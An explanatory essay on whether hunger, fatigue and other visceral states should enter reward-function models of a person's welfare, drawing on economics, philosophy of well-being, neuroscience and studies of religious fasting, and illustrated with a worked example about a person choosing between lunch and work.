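# Should Hunger, Fatigue and Other Visceral States Count in a Model of Human Welfare?

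## Visceral states, reward functions and welfare

Hunger, thirst, fatigue, pain, fear, anger and craving are passing conditions of body and mind that psychologists and economists call visceral factors, or visceral states. Some economists, philosophers and AI researchers model welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person, with a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each event or step in the person's life. Visceral states are hard to fit into such a model because they do several things at once. Hunger feels bad, which is a reason to count it as a harm. It also makes a sandwich worth more, which looks more like a fact about the person's circumstances. And very hungry, tired or angry people sometimes make choices they soon regret, so a modeller has some reason to discount part of the state's effect on their choices.

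### The two marks of a visceral state

In *Out of Control*, the economist Loewenstein (1996) defined visceral factors by two effects. They directly change how a person feels, usually for the worse, and they change how desirable different goods and actions are relative to each other. Hunger is unpleasant, makes eating more attractive, and shifts the appeal of other activities, such as sex. Anger is typically unpleasant and increases the taste for aggression. Pain is unpleasant and raises the value of a painkiller.

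A simple test of how a visceral state affects feeling is to ask whether a person who consumes the same things either way would be better off hungry or sated, in pain or free of it. Loewenstein thought the answer was as obvious as whether one would rather consume more or less. It is much less clear whether a person would be better off with different tastes, meaning fairly stable likings for one thing over another.

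The two effects can oppose each other, since hunger makes the present hour worse and the next meal better. In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) artificially switched on mice's AgRP neurons, brain cells that promote hunger, and measured the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation and learning. With these cells active, food set off a much larger dopamine response, while the response to cocaine fell. Without food or another stimulus, the cells produced no sustained rise in dopamine. Bacharach and colleagues concluded that hunger is "intrinsically unpleasant" and yet makes eating much more rewarding. Their own measurements bear on the reward of eating, and they rely on earlier work for the unpleasantness. Dopamine release in mice is also only indirect evidence of how people feel.

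### States, actions, rewards and policies

Reward functions come from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a sequence of choices. Each step begins in a state, a description of the situation that includes everything about the past that still affects the future. The decision maker takes an action, the situation changes, often partly by chance, and the reward function assigns the step a number, called its reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, such as "eat when hungry, otherwise work". The best policy has the highest expected total reward over all the steps, so it can include a visit to the dentist even if the reward that day is low.

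The word "state" has two meanings here: a visceral state is a condition of the person, while a state in a Markov decision process is a description of everything relevant. We will call the second the situation. The situation can include the body. If skipping breakfast affects what happens at noon, a complete description of noon has to mention either the missed breakfast or the resulting hunger. The reward for a step is R(s, x, s′), where s is the situation beforehand, x is what the person does, and s′ is the situation afterwards.

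This mathematics does not define what the numbers mean. The designer of a chess program can assign one point for a win, minus one for a loss and zero for everything else. Nobody has written down such numbers for a human life, and "a person's reward function" has at least three meanings in the literature.

### Three things called a reward function

By "reward", neuroscientists often mean a learning signal in the brain. Dopamine cells fire in short bursts when an animal detects a sign that food or water is coming, and many researchers think these bursts teach the animal which signs to follow. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) trained eleven mice to tell apart two tones, one for food and one for water, and to poke their noses into the matching port. After a night without food, the mice correctly completed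 68% of the food trials and 29% of the water trials. After a night without water, the figures were almost exactly reversed. The dopamine signal followed the same pattern. In hungry mice it peaked at 7.6 (in standardised units) after the food tone and 4.6 after the water tone; in thirsty mice it peaked at 8.4 after the water tone and 4.4 after the food tone.

This signal depends heavily on bodily need, but it would be a mistake to read it as a welfare score. A hungry mouse shows a bigger response to the food tone than to the water tone, which is not evidence that hunger has benefited the mouse. In *Where does value come from?*, the Oxford psychologists Juechems and Summerfield describe a further difficulty, which they call the reward paradox. Video game software awards points, but an animal in nature gets only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out their value for itself.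 They also describe a theory on which an animal may like sugar for its taste, while how much it wants sugar depends on how hungry it is. If wanting and liking can differ in this way, strongly wanting food is weak evidence of how much good the food will do.

In AI research, a person's "reward function" usually means something that researchers estimate from the person's behaviour. They collect choices, ratings or clicks and look for a function that would account for them, a procedure known as reward learning. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) informally defines a human's reward function as whatever a state-of-the-art learning technique produces when applied to that person in their current cognitive state. The cognitive state, written θ, covers everything inside a person that affects their evaluations at that moment, including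 tastes, beliefs, emotions and visceral factors. Present techniques do not separate these ingredients. Carroll and colleagues note that researchers may therefore infer a preference for clickbait from people's clicks, an intention to lose from a weak chess player's moves, or a preference for giving in when someone eats a doughnut they had resolved not to eat.

The estimated reward function also depends on what researchers assume about how people choose. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares two assumptions about someone who picks the better of two stretches of behaviour. The person may prefer the stretch with the larger sum of rewards, or the one with less regret, meaning that it departs less from the best course available. If people's choices follow the regret model, the method based on it provably recovers the best policies, given unlimited choices to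 learn from. The method based on sums has no such guarantee, even when people's choices fit its assumption. The regret model also did better with the choices of actual people.

Finally, the number can measure welfare, or how much better or worse a step makes a life for the person living it. This is the sense that matters when someone asks whether hunger should count. The estimated function may be useful evidence of welfare, but the two can differ, as the weak chess player shows. Whether they differ for a hungry person's lunch depends partly on what welfare is.

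### What welfare might consist in

Philosophers usually sort the answers into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows that division.

According to hedonism, welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, the value of an experience depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts.

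Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they desire. They differ over whether the desires that matter are those of the present moment, those that span a whole life, or those the person would still have if fully informed.

Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person, and not merely because they give pleasure or satisfy a desire. Pleasure can still be on the list.

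Each of these views leaves room for hunger to count as bad. A hedonist counts the unpleasantness directly. A desire theorist can point out that hungry people generally want their hunger to stop (someone on a religious fast may be an exception), and an objective-list theorist can list suffering as bad for people. They are more likely to disagree about how much the meal adds to welfare. A hedonist has to know how much pleasure it gives, while a desire theorist has to know how much the person wants it and then decide whether a want that will be gone in half an hour should get full weight.

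Economists have mostly used a version of the desire theory for a practical reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pleasure and pain are in people's heads and hard to measure, whereas economists can observe people's choices and use them to rank their preferences. But people make choices while hungry, tired, annoyed or comfortable, and the preferences their choices reveal may depend heavily on how they feel at the time.

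### Ana's hour

In an invented example, Ana has a free hour and can either eat a meal or do work she cares about. The table gives the value of each option to her and how much worse hunger itself makes the hour for her, whichever she chooses.

| Ana's condition | Meal | Hour of work | Cost of the hunger itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Sated | 2 | 5 | 0 |

When Ana is hungry she eats, because eating is worth 8 to her and working is worth 5. When she is sated she works, because eating is then worth only 2. These choices are consistent, and they don't require her to care less about her work at noon than at two o'clock. The 3 subtracted for hunger doesn't affect her choice, because it applies for the hour whether she eats or works. Subtracting it leaves totals of 5 and 2, so the meal is still ahead by the same margin. Someone who only watched her choose between the meal and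 the work therefore couldn't discover the 3. They couldn't discover the 8 either, since she would eat if the meal were worth anything above 5.

The 5 for work is easy to accept as part of a model of Ana's good. The other numbers are less straightforward because they all involve hunger, which a modeller might put in any of three places.

### Three places for a visceral state

Hunger can be a term in the reward. Write a for the level of a visceral state, v(x, a) for what a thing x is worth to the person in that state, and k(a) for how bad the state is in itself. A reward function that counts both is

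R = v(x, a) − k(a).

When Ana is hungry, k(a) is 3. Including hunger in this term means treating it as a harm in itself, much like a headache, however she spends the hour.

Hunger can also be part of the situation on which reward depends. In the formula, v(x, a) depends on a, so the meal is worth 8 at one level of hunger and 2 at another. The rule stays the same all day and only its input changes, just as an umbrella is worth more in the rain without any change in people's attitude to umbrellas. Juechems and Summerfield consider a version of this idea in which "I am hungry" is a fact about the environment, like the presence of an apple. They find it harder to defend once other influences are included. A hamburger may be worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian, and it seems odd to count nerves or a moral conviction as part of the external environment.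 The mathematics does not require the situation to be external, so the objection applies more to this description of the model than to the model itself. It does show that someone must decide which parts of a person count as circumstances and which as the person's own standpoint.

The influence of hunger may be an error that the modeller should remove. Loewenstein distinguished the value that a person's behaviour implies from the value that the person regards as being in their own interest, and proposed that the gap between them widens as the visceral state grows stronger. For example, someone who is slightly tired may sensibly leave work early to catch up on rest. People who are more tired may put the alarm clock on the far side of the room because they know they would otherwise turn it off and go back to sleep. At the extreme, drivers fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to. People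 also make errors across time, since in one state they often misjudge what they will want in another.

A visceral state's influence on a choice is a distortion to the extent that it departs from what the option is really worth, and measuring that departure requires a stated standard of worth. Suppose that, by some such standard, the meal is worth 6 to Ana when she is hungry, while her behaviour implies a value of 8. She then overrates the meal but is still right to go to lunch. If the meal is worth only 4, going to lunch is a mistake, though her behaviour is the same in both cases.

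Hunger can belong in more than one of these places. The 3 may belong in the reward, the rise in the meal's value from 2 to 8 may belong in the situation, and some of that rise may be error. A modeller who makes a single decision that hunger "counts" or "does not count" will almost certainly get one of the numbers wrong.

In appendix A.3, Carroll and colleagues ask whether "visceral factors, satiation, and belief change" should count as changes in a person's reward function. They lean towards no. For example, if someone who has just eaten breakfast does not want an AI assistant to serve it again, it is debatable whether their reward function has changed. But they leave the question open, because answering no requires separating such factors from preferences, which they think is very hard. Their question is narrower than the one about welfare, because hunger can affect reward even when the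 reward function stays the same. For example, a fixed reward function could subtract 3 for every hour that Ana is hungry.

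## The direct cost of being hungry or tired

The main argument for giving hunger its own term, k(a), comes from Loewenstein, who asked whether a person would be better off hungry or sated if consumption were held fixed. The answer is obvious for hunger, but the same kind of question about tastes has no obvious answer, so he concluded that visceral factors "resemble consumption, not tastes".

A model with no term for hunger itself could account for hunger only through the value of other things, mainly meals. It would rate an hour of the same desk work equally whether the person was hungry or full. That is hard to believe, and the term k(a) is meant to correct it.

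### Hungry compared with what?

The result of Loewenstein's comparison depends on what the person consumes. Suppose Ana will eat the meal whether she arrives hungry or sated. If she arrives hungry, the meal adds 8 to her welfare and the hunger subtracts 3, for a net gain of 5. If she arrives sated, the net gain is only 2. She is better off arriving hungry, and people who skip lunch before a wedding dinner are counting on the same effect.

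Loewenstein's equations allow for this. Hunger raises the value of a solid meal but hurts "when no food is forthcoming", and its zero point is the level at which going without food neither raises nor lowers a person's utility. k(a) is the value of eating nothing at a given level of hunger, with the sign reversed, though Loewenstein did not write it as a separate term. Hunger lowers the value of Ana's hour of work, which includes no food, from 5 to 2, so her k is 3.

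Some baseline of this kind is unavoidable, because a modeller could add 10 to the value of everything Ana does while hungry, add 10 to k as well, and leave all the totals unchanged. The baseline is harder to pick for fatigue, since a tired person usually also works worse. If an hour at her desk is worth 1 when Ana is tired and 5 when she is rested, the difference of 4 comes partly from poor work and partly from the feeling of being tired. Comparing a tired and a rested hour on the sofa would come closer to isolating the feeling.

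Hunger should lower the reward in the hour a person feels it, even though it is useful. A reward function adds up many steps, so the benefit of having eaten in time is counted in later ones. Loewenstein stressed the usefulness of such signals: children born unable to feel pain need constant watching, and he thought that lacking even one of these signals greatly lowers a person's quality of life. This is a reason to want the capacity for hunger, but the feeling itself is still unpleasant. As Loewenstein noted, natural selection favours reproduction, not happiness, so a signal can be useful and still make a person miserable.

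### If the person does not mind

Hedonists can account for k most easily, though their theory needs a small change. They usually state it in terms of pleasure and pain, and ordinary tiredness is not a pain. Heathwood (2022) points out that some experiences are typically unpleasant without being painful, and argues that a theory on which pleasure is the basic good should count them as bad. If hedonism does so, k(a) measures how unpleasant the state is.

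So k depends on the feeling of hunger, not on the state of the stomach or on behaviour. Loewenstein retold the case of a woman who had gained more than a hundred pounds after brain surgery. At lunchtime she told an examiner that she was not hungry and did not want a steak. Minutes later she pushed other patients aside and stuffed food into her mouth with both hands. When asked again, she gave the same answers. If her answers were accurate, she behaved as hungry people do without feeling any of the unpleasantness of hunger, and a hedonist would set her k at zero.

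For a desire theorist, hunger is bad because the person wants it to stop. But someone absorbed in a novel may notice an empty stomach and not mind it. Whether that hunger is bad for them depends partly on what unpleasantness is. In *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, Heathwood (2007) defends the view that a sensation is a pleasure when the person wants to be feeling it. If a sensation is likewise unpleasant when the person is averse to feeling it, then hunger that the reader really doesn't mind isn't unpleasant, and hedonists and desire theorists can agree on a k of zero. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood argues that the most plausible forms of the two theories are the same theory.

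Rachels (2000), in *Is unpleasantness intrinsic to unpleasant experiences?*, takes the opposing view that unpleasantness is in the experience itself. He rejects the idea that a backache or a moment of nausea is unpleasant because it represents damage to the body, or because it inclines the person to fight it. He also rejects the idea that its unpleasantness consists in the person's disliking it, though he describes his objections here as less compelling. On his view, the reader's hunger could be unpleasant even though the reader doesn't mind it, so a hedonist could count it as a loss of welfare where a desire theorist would not. Such cases are few, since most people who are hungry enough to notice would rather not be.

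Objective-list theorists need something bad on their list. If it contains only goods, a miserable hour can score zero for pleasure but not below zero. Heathwood notes that the problem of what is bad for people extends beyond hedonists to the much larger group who count pleasure as one good among several. If the list includes unpleasant experience as a bad, it can account for k. A list that also includes bodily health could count the ravenous patient's condition as bad for her even if she felt nothing, but it would be counting her poor health, which is separate from k.

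### Why the cost cancels

All of these theories are consistent with a positive k for ordinary hunger, but none of them determines how large it is. Ana's choice between the meal and the work could not reveal it, and neither could any other choice made within a single state.

Take any two things x and y that a person could do while in visceral state a. The person prefers x when

v(x, a) − k(a) > v(y, a) − k(a).

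The same k(a) stands on both sides, so it cancels, leaving v(x, a) > v(y, a). Ana's choice at noon looks like this if hunger costs her 3, and if it costs her 30:

| Cost of hunger | Total if she eats | Total if she works | Eating is ahead by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 30 | −22 | −25 | 3 |

Ana is having an ordinary lunch break in the first case and is in torment in the second. She eats in both cases and would turn down the same bribes to skip the meal.

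Gambles don't help. If Ana can accept a 50% chance of a meal, she is hungry whether she wins or loses, so k drops out again. Allowing for mistakes doesn't help either. Researchers who estimate reward functions often assume that the better an option is relative to the alternative, the more often people choose it. Under one standard version of this assumption, if eating is ahead by 3, Ana eats about 95% of the time, whatever k is. A researcher with a million of her lunchtime choices, all made while equally hungry, could fit them equally well with a k of 3, 30 or −30, even though −30 would mean that being hungry directly makes her better off. Leaving k out of the model amounts to setting it to zero, and her choices don't support that value either.

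### Choices between hungry and sated hours

k no longer cancels out when a choice affects how hungry the person will be. Suppose Ana has two free hours instead of one and stays hungry until she has eaten. If she eats and then works, she gets 8 + 5 and is hungry for one hour, so her total is 13 − k. If she works and then eats, she gets 5 + 8 and is hungry for two hours, so her total is 13 − 2k, which is lower by k.

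If she is now offered a bonus worth 10 for working in the first hour, her choice depends on k. If k is 3, she takes the bonus and eats later, for a total of 17 instead of 10. If k is 30, she eats first and gives up the bonus. An observer could find k by varying the bonus, because she switches when the bonus equals k.

Paying to avoid hunger works in a similar way, but the price is easy to misread. Suppose Ana can pay to be sated for the next hour. If a meal is within reach, she gets 8 − 3 = 5 when hungry and 5 from working when sated, so she would pay nothing, although her hunger costs her 3. If no food is available, she would pay up to 3. The price therefore measures k only if the person would do the same thing hungry or sated and the value of doing it doesn't depend on hunger. A traveller on a long flight without meals would be a better subject than someone outside a restaurant.

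The price a person names may also depend on their state when they name it. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, cite an experiment in which long-term heroin addicts put a money value on a future dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. The dose, the date and the state they would be in when they took it were the same for everyone. Addicts who were sated when they answered valued the dose significantly less than those who were deprived. If hunger works the same way, Ana will name a higher price for avoiding tomorrow's hunger when asked before lunch than when asked after it, and at most one of those prices can equal k.

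### What no choice can reveal

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, raise a deeper difficulty, which arises if people's happiness with an outcome depends partly on what else they could have chosen. Let h(x|X) be a person's happiness on choosing x from the set of options X, and assume that the person is perfectly rational and always picks the x with the highest h. They prove that any record of choices, however long, is consistent with any one of the sets being the best to face. Adding a constant to the happiness of every option in one set changes no choice within it, because the constant cancels just as k does, but a large enough constant makes that set the best of all.

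In their main example, which is deliberately absurd, a person would be happiest with a painful early death as the only possible outcome, less happy choosing cake when death was also available, and least happy choosing death when cake was available. This person always chooses cake. Offering them a choice between "death only" and "death or cake" wouldn't reveal their preference for the first, because the offer itself makes cake available. They would take the second option and eat the cake. A more ordinary case is a person who would be happier with no sweets in the house but never gets rid of them, because doing so would mean admitting to weakness.

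Kőszegi and Rabin proved this for sets of options, and only conjectured that their main points extend to other features of a situation. The difficulty could arise with hunger because offering someone a way out of it turns it into hunger they could have avoided. A person keeping a religious fast might refuse a pill that removes hunger, out of loyalty to the fast, and still be happier if the hunger had never come. The refusal would be compatible with a k of 0 or of 30.

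Both authors think that inferring welfare from choices, with sensible extra assumptions, is the best scientific approach so far, but they want economists to admit that they are making those assumptions. Inferring k from the price of an airport sandwich, for example, requires assuming that being able to buy the sandwich does not itself change how bad the hunger is. That seems safe for most travellers but much more doubtful for people who are fasting.

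### Asking people how bad it feels

The other source of evidence is what people report. People can report intense hunger even when researchers have no choice to observe, and their ratings can distinguish ordinary lunchtime hunger from torment. But somebody has to convert a rating of 6 out of 10 into a value of k, such as 3, in the model's units for the value of meals and work.

Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, call a general form of this the Aggregation Problem. People feel hunger, anger and elation separately, and any rule for adding them up is not itself a feeling. Asking people to rate their "happiness" doesn't solve the problem, because each person adds up the feelings according to their own understanding of the word. Bernheim and colleagues instead used choices to estimate how much each feeling mattered to people. In an online experiment, 2,740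 participants rated the feelings they expected from different ways of dividing money between two people, and chose between them. The researchers then compared the same division when the participant chose it and when a computer did. In the main comparison, participants were better off when the computer chose, which their choices between divisions could not have shown.

The same method could estimate how much weight people give to hunger, although nobody in the experiment was choosing between lunch and work. Researchers would ask people how hungry, bored or pleased they expected to be under various plans, then see how much pleasure they gave up or boredom they accepted to be less hungry. The weights would reflect any mistakes people made in those choices.

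Reports and choices can also disagree sharply. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, asked patients with a colostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, how many months they would give up to have normal bowel function if they had 120 months to live. The median answer was 18, or 15% of their remaining life, though such patients report moods close to those of healthy people. Loewenstein and Ubel think that mood ratings miss things that matter to people, such as meaning and the ability to do things, and that willingness to make sacrifices can rest on wrong predictions. They see no simple way to choose between the measures and recommend combining them case by case. The gap is probably smaller for a missed lunch, since nobody has time to adapt, but it could be large for someone who has been tired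 for ten years and no longer remembers feeling rested.

### Hunger and effort that people choose

Hundreds of millions of Muslims choose to fast from dawn to sunset for a month each year. This is surprising if hunger makes an hour worse, and more so if the fast leaves them happier.

Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott (2015), in *Does Religion Affect Economic Growth and Happiness?*, found evidence that religion affects both. Ramadan follows a lunar calendar and moves through the seasons over about 33 years, so the length of the daily fast depends on the year and the country's distance from the equator. Turks fast for longer than Bangladeshis when Ramadan falls in the northern summer, and for less time when it falls in winter. They compared survey answers given by about 70,000 Muslims in 83 countries between 1981 and 2014, and removed fixed differences between countries and between years, which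 left variation in fasting hours that nobody had chosen.

Muslims reported higher well-being when fasts were longer. The peak difference between Turkey and Bangladesh, about 1.4 hours a day, corresponded to a rise of about 5 percentage points in the share of Muslims who called themselves happy. Depending on the specification, a typical increase in fasting hours raised the happiness measure by 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations and life satisfaction by 0.32 to 0.37. The well-being of non-Muslims in non-Muslim countries did not change. Economic growth in Muslim countries fell as fasts lengthened, so people reported being happier despite being somewhat poorer.

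This is strong evidence about fasting as a practice but weak evidence about hunger. Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott matched each answer to the last Ramadan before the survey year, and in the latest wave fewer than 1% of the Muslim respondents were interviewed during Ramadan. Almost all respondents were therefore judging their lives as a whole at a time when they weren't fasting. The study also compares longer fasts with shorter ones, not fasting with not fasting. Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott favour a social explanation, in which a stricter fast puts off less committed members and draws the committed ones closer together, and their data on mosque attendance fit this account. Members would then be putting up with hunger in order to belong to a more devoted group.

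In *A Cross-Cultural Analysis of Religious Fasting and Well-Being*, Moon, Barlev and colleagues built a weekly index of well-being for 16 Muslim-majority countries from Google searches about sadness, stress, apathy, depression and antidepressants, counting fewer searches as higher well-being. From 2011 to 2025 the index was 0.28 points higher during Ramadan than in ordinary weeks. When they assigned the fast to random dates a thousand times, no set of dates produced a rise that large. But the index was already up two weeks before Ramadan, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from something other than hunger. Longer days, which lengthen the daily fast, had no clear effect. They found no reliable change around Yom Kippur in Israel, and slightly lower scores in Utah in weeks that began with a Latter-day Saint fast, but weekly data can easily miss the effects of these fasts because each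 lasts only about a day.

Studies of how people feel during the day instead suggest that fasting makes them feel worse, though the studies are small and don't all agree. *Effects of Ramadan fasting on the diurnal variations* followed 11 professional footballers, who reported more fatigue and less vigour late in Ramadan than before it, but only in the afternoon. *Does Ramadan fasting influence time-motion metrics and psychophysiological responses in soccer players* found no significant difference in mood scores between fed and fasted conditions. *Nutritional, sleep, physical activity, and quality-of-life changes during Ramadan fasting* found that fasters were sleepier by day than people who were not fasting, and one participant in *Experiences of fasting during Ramadan in British Muslims* stopped fasting because it had become impossible to concentrate on exams. Lost sleep probably explains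 some of these effects. On balance, fasting seems to leave people worse off in some respects during the afternoon, even though it leaves them better off over the year.

A positive k is compatible with both findings, because a state can be unpleasant and still be worth having for what it is part of. Suppose an hour of keeping the fast is worth 12 to a believer and the hunger subtracts 3. The total of 9 is still more than the 5 the believer would get from an hour of work on a full stomach, so the believer turns down food all day. An observer can't infer anything about k from this, for the same reason that they couldn't from Ana's lunch.

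Someone who has to fast before a blood test should take the pill that removes hunger, since the hunger contributes nothing to the test. But a believer may think that a fast without hunger is hardly a fast. If the pill lowers the value of the hour from 12 to 6, taking it saves the hunger cost of 3 but loses 6 in value, so refusing it is sensible. In the model, such a fast, like a meal, is worth more to a hungry person, so the benefit belongs in v(x, a), while k stays at 3.

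Endurance sport has the same structure. A marathon runner at the thirty-fifth kilometre could end the fatigue by stopping, or reach the finish sooner by taxi, but would then not have run a marathon. Some runners say they like the exertion. For them, that part of the fatigue may not be unpleasant, and k should be lower. Others hate the last hour but are glad for years afterwards that they ran it.

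A hunger strike differs in that the striker may not expect to gain anything. The protest has force because hunger is bad for the person who endures it, so a model that sets k to zero would leave out what makes the strike a sacrifice. Choosing to strike doesn't necessarily mean that striking is good for the striker. A desire theorist might count the success of the cause as part of the striker's welfare. A hedonist would count only the feelings, and could conclude that the striker has knowingly made their life worse for the sake of other people.

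A rival account is that the faster's hunger costs less than 3 because its meaning changes how it feels. Moon and colleagues suggest that fasting may help people reinterpret discomfort. If they are right, the cost depends on what the person is doing as well as how hungry they are, and k(a) would have to become k(x, a). Both accounts can give the same total of 9, with the hour worth 12 and the hunger costing 3, or the hour worth 10 and the hunger costing 1, so the believer's choices during the fast would be the same on either. They differ over how the hunger feels, so the way to test them would be to ask fasters, and equally hungry people who simply missed lunch, how unpleasant it is.

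## Hunger as part of the situation, not of the reward

Subtracting k(a) accounts for how unpleasant hunger is, but it doesn't explain why Ana eats at noon and works at two. Her choice changes because hunger raises the value of a meal to her from 2 to 8. A modeller could give Ana different reward functions at noon and at two, or keep a single function all day and make hunger one of its inputs.

### Two equations for state-dependent value

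Loewenstein kept a single function. He wrote a person's total utility as a sum over times t:

U = Σ u(xₜ₁, …, xₜₙ, aₜ₁, …, aₜₘ, t)  (1)

The x's are the amounts of the different things the person consumes at time t, and the a's are the levels of hunger, thirst, fear and other visceral factors at that time. An experimenter might measure hunger as hours without food. When the person gets hungry, one of the a's changes, but the function u stays the same.

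Equation (1) allows every visceral factor to affect the value of everything the person does. Loewenstein also gave a simpler version, in which at most one visceral factor affects each kind of consumption:

U = Σ u(v₁(xₜ₁, aₜ₁, t), …, vₙ(xₜₙ, aₜₙ, t))  (2)

Here v₁ might be the value of a meal at time t, given how hungry the person will be by then. It rises with the amount consumed and falls with the delay. The outer function u represents the person's stable preferences between kinds of consumption, such as dining out and dancing.

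Ana's numbers fit equation (2) if u simply adds the value she gets from food to the value she gets from work.

| Ana's hour | Value from food | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, eats | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Hungry, works | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| Sated, eats | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sated, works | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Hunger changes only the food column. The −3 is the direct harm from hunger when there is no food, and the meal is worth 8 because it takes her from −3 to 5.

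Equation (2) doesn't fit many states. Hunger changes the appeal of more than food, and fatigue affects almost everything. Equation (1) can handle these cases, but the modeller may have to estimate many more effects. With five visceral factors and twenty activities, there are up to a hundred, compared with at most twenty in equation (2).

### Adding hunger to the description

Suppose a modeller describes Ana's situation at both noon and two o'clock as "at her desk with a free hour", but she eats at noon and works at two. No single reward function of that description can rank eating above working and working above eating, so the modeller has to give her two functions and say she switched between them.

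If the description of the situation includes hunger, the two cases differ, and one function R(s, x) can cover both. In the hungry situation it gives 5 for eating and 2 for working, and in the sated situation it gives 2 for eating and 5 for working. Ana's preferences no longer reverse, because she is ranking a different pair of options in each situation.

The modeller also has to describe how hunger comes and goes. Eating makes Ana sated, working leaves her as hungry as she was, and a few hours without food make her hungry again. These facts belong in the part of the model that predicts the next situation, so that the model can be used to plan for hunger she doesn't yet feel. Suppose Ana has just had breakfast and is deciding whether to pack a lunch. The fixed function gives noon a value of 5 if she has food and 2 if she doesn't, so packing is worthwhile if the effort subtracts less than 3.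 A modeller who treated her ranking after breakfast as her taste, and applied it to noon, would value the meal at 2 and the work at 5, and would conclude that lunch isn't worth packing even if it takes no effort.

Animals seem to value food roughly as if hunger were part of their situation rather than part of the reward. Juechems and Summerfield cite evidence that animals immediately adjust how fast they approach food to how sated they are, whatever their earlier training. If hunger gave them a new reward function that they had to learn from experience, the adjustment should take longer. Juechems and Summerfield also point out that laboratory practice can hide this effect. Researchers usually end a session when a monkey is no longer thirsty enough to work for liquid, so the data come almost entirely from thirsty monkeys and the value of a drink looks constant.

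### Is a passing state a change of taste?

Economists have long asked whether passing conditions are changes in taste. Carroll and colleagues cite Harsanyi's *Welfare economics of variable tastes* (1953) as an early source on the question. Usage is still mixed. The abstract of *Predicting Hunger* (1998) describes preferences as fluctuating with hunger. *The Behavioral Economics of Intrapersonal Conflict* (2021) classes predictable fluctuations of this kind as "changing tastes" and cites Loewenstein, although he argued that visceral factors are not tastes.

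Loewenstein accepted that one could treat visceral factors as inputs into tastes "from a purely formal standpoint", but thought this would hide important differences. Unlike tastes, visceral factors directly make a person worse off. They also change faster than tastes. They vary predictably with circumstances such as the time since the last meal, and they pass without permanently changing how the person tends to behave. Tastes change slowly through experience and reflection, in ways people typically don't foresee, and the changes last. He also held that visceral factors depend on chemical regulation in the core of the brain, while tastes depend on information stored in memory.

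The difference in mechanism is the least helpful of these for a theory of welfare, since a liking for jazz would still be a taste even if it depended on brain chemistry. Predictability is more useful because Ana's appetite rises around noon and falls after a meal, so a modeller can treat it as a changing quantity.

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, went much further and proposed treating all tastes as stable over time and similar between people. On their theory, households use goods, time and skill to produce the things they really want, called commodities, and get utility from these rather than directly from the goods. For example, someone who hears a lot of good music tends to want more of it. Stigler and Becker attribute this to practice rather than to a change in taste, which is the usual explanation. Practice makes the listener better at getting "music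 appreciation" out of an hour of listening, so each unit of it takes less time. The same approach works for lunch if the commodity is the enjoyment of eating and an empty stomach helps a sandwich produce more of it. Ana wants enjoyment just as much at two o'clock, but the sandwich no longer gives her much.

They prefer this approach because they think it produces better research. An economist who assumes stable tastes keeps looking for a hidden price or income to explain a change in behaviour, rather than attributing it to a change in taste and stopping there. This is good advice when there is a plausible missing variable, as there is with hunger, but it is a weak reason to think that what is good for a person never changes.

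Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, quote the philosopher Richard Bradley's reply that keeping tastes fixed may require suppositions as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. This objection applies less to hunger than to most explanations, because an experimenter can withhold food and observe the effect, while a stock of "music capital" is much harder to measure.

Another way to keep tastes fixed is to say that the person has learned something. If you are indifferent between two lottery tickets and then find out which one has won, you will prefer that one. Strohmaier and Messerli call this a derived preference change, because your underlying preference for winning hasn't changed. But between noon and two o'clock, Ana learns nothing about the sandwich except what it would now be like for her to eat it.

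Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, give a further reason why learning can't explain such cases. New information rules possibilities out for good, so a preference that changes only through learning shouldn't keep switching back and forth, as Ana's does every day. In their model, a person's ranking of combinations of properties stays fixed, but the properties that motivate her can change from moment to moment. Suppose Ana ranks "filling" above "makes progress on my work", and either one above neither. With this ranking, she eats when she is hungry, because both properties motivate her, and works when she is sated, because only progress does.

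Dietrich and List also show that someone who wants to keep preferences stable can rewrite this model. The ranking of properties becomes a fixed preference between options as the person perceives them, and hunger changes the perception. They think psychology may have to decide between the two versions. As descriptions of Ana's lunch, the versions therefore differ in little more than wording. The important question for welfare is whether a property deserves the influence it has. Their model can address this question by comparing the properties that motivate a person with those that ought to. A hungry person has good reason to care that a meal is filling, but a shopper may not have as good a reason to buy a second cake because the bakery smells wonderful.

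### Keeping hunger out of the learned preferences

Carroll and colleagues lean against counting satiation as a change in the reward function. They find it somewhat disingenuous to say that a person who turns down a second breakfast has an "instantaneous" preference against food. They compare the case to a change of belief. If someone wants an AI system to behave differently only because they have learned a new fact, it would be strange to say that their reward function has changed.

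But this treatment works only if researchers fully separate hunger from the person's preferences. Suppose they record half of Ana's choices at noon and half at two, without recording how hungry she is. Under the assumption about choice and error described earlier, she eats about 95% of the time at noon and 5% of the time at two, or half the time overall. The function that best fits these records gives the meal and the work the same value, which is wrong at both times. An AI assistant using this function would have no reason at any hour to prefer bringing her lunch to leaving her alone.

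If the researchers recorded only Ana's noon choices, they would conclude that she simply likes meals a lot. If they later added a bonus for hunger, the system would count the hunger twice. Carroll and colleagues think researchers may have to accept some mixing of the situation with the reward. A learned reward function will then seem to change when a person gets hungry, even if no real preference has changed.

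### Whose judgement the fixed function uses

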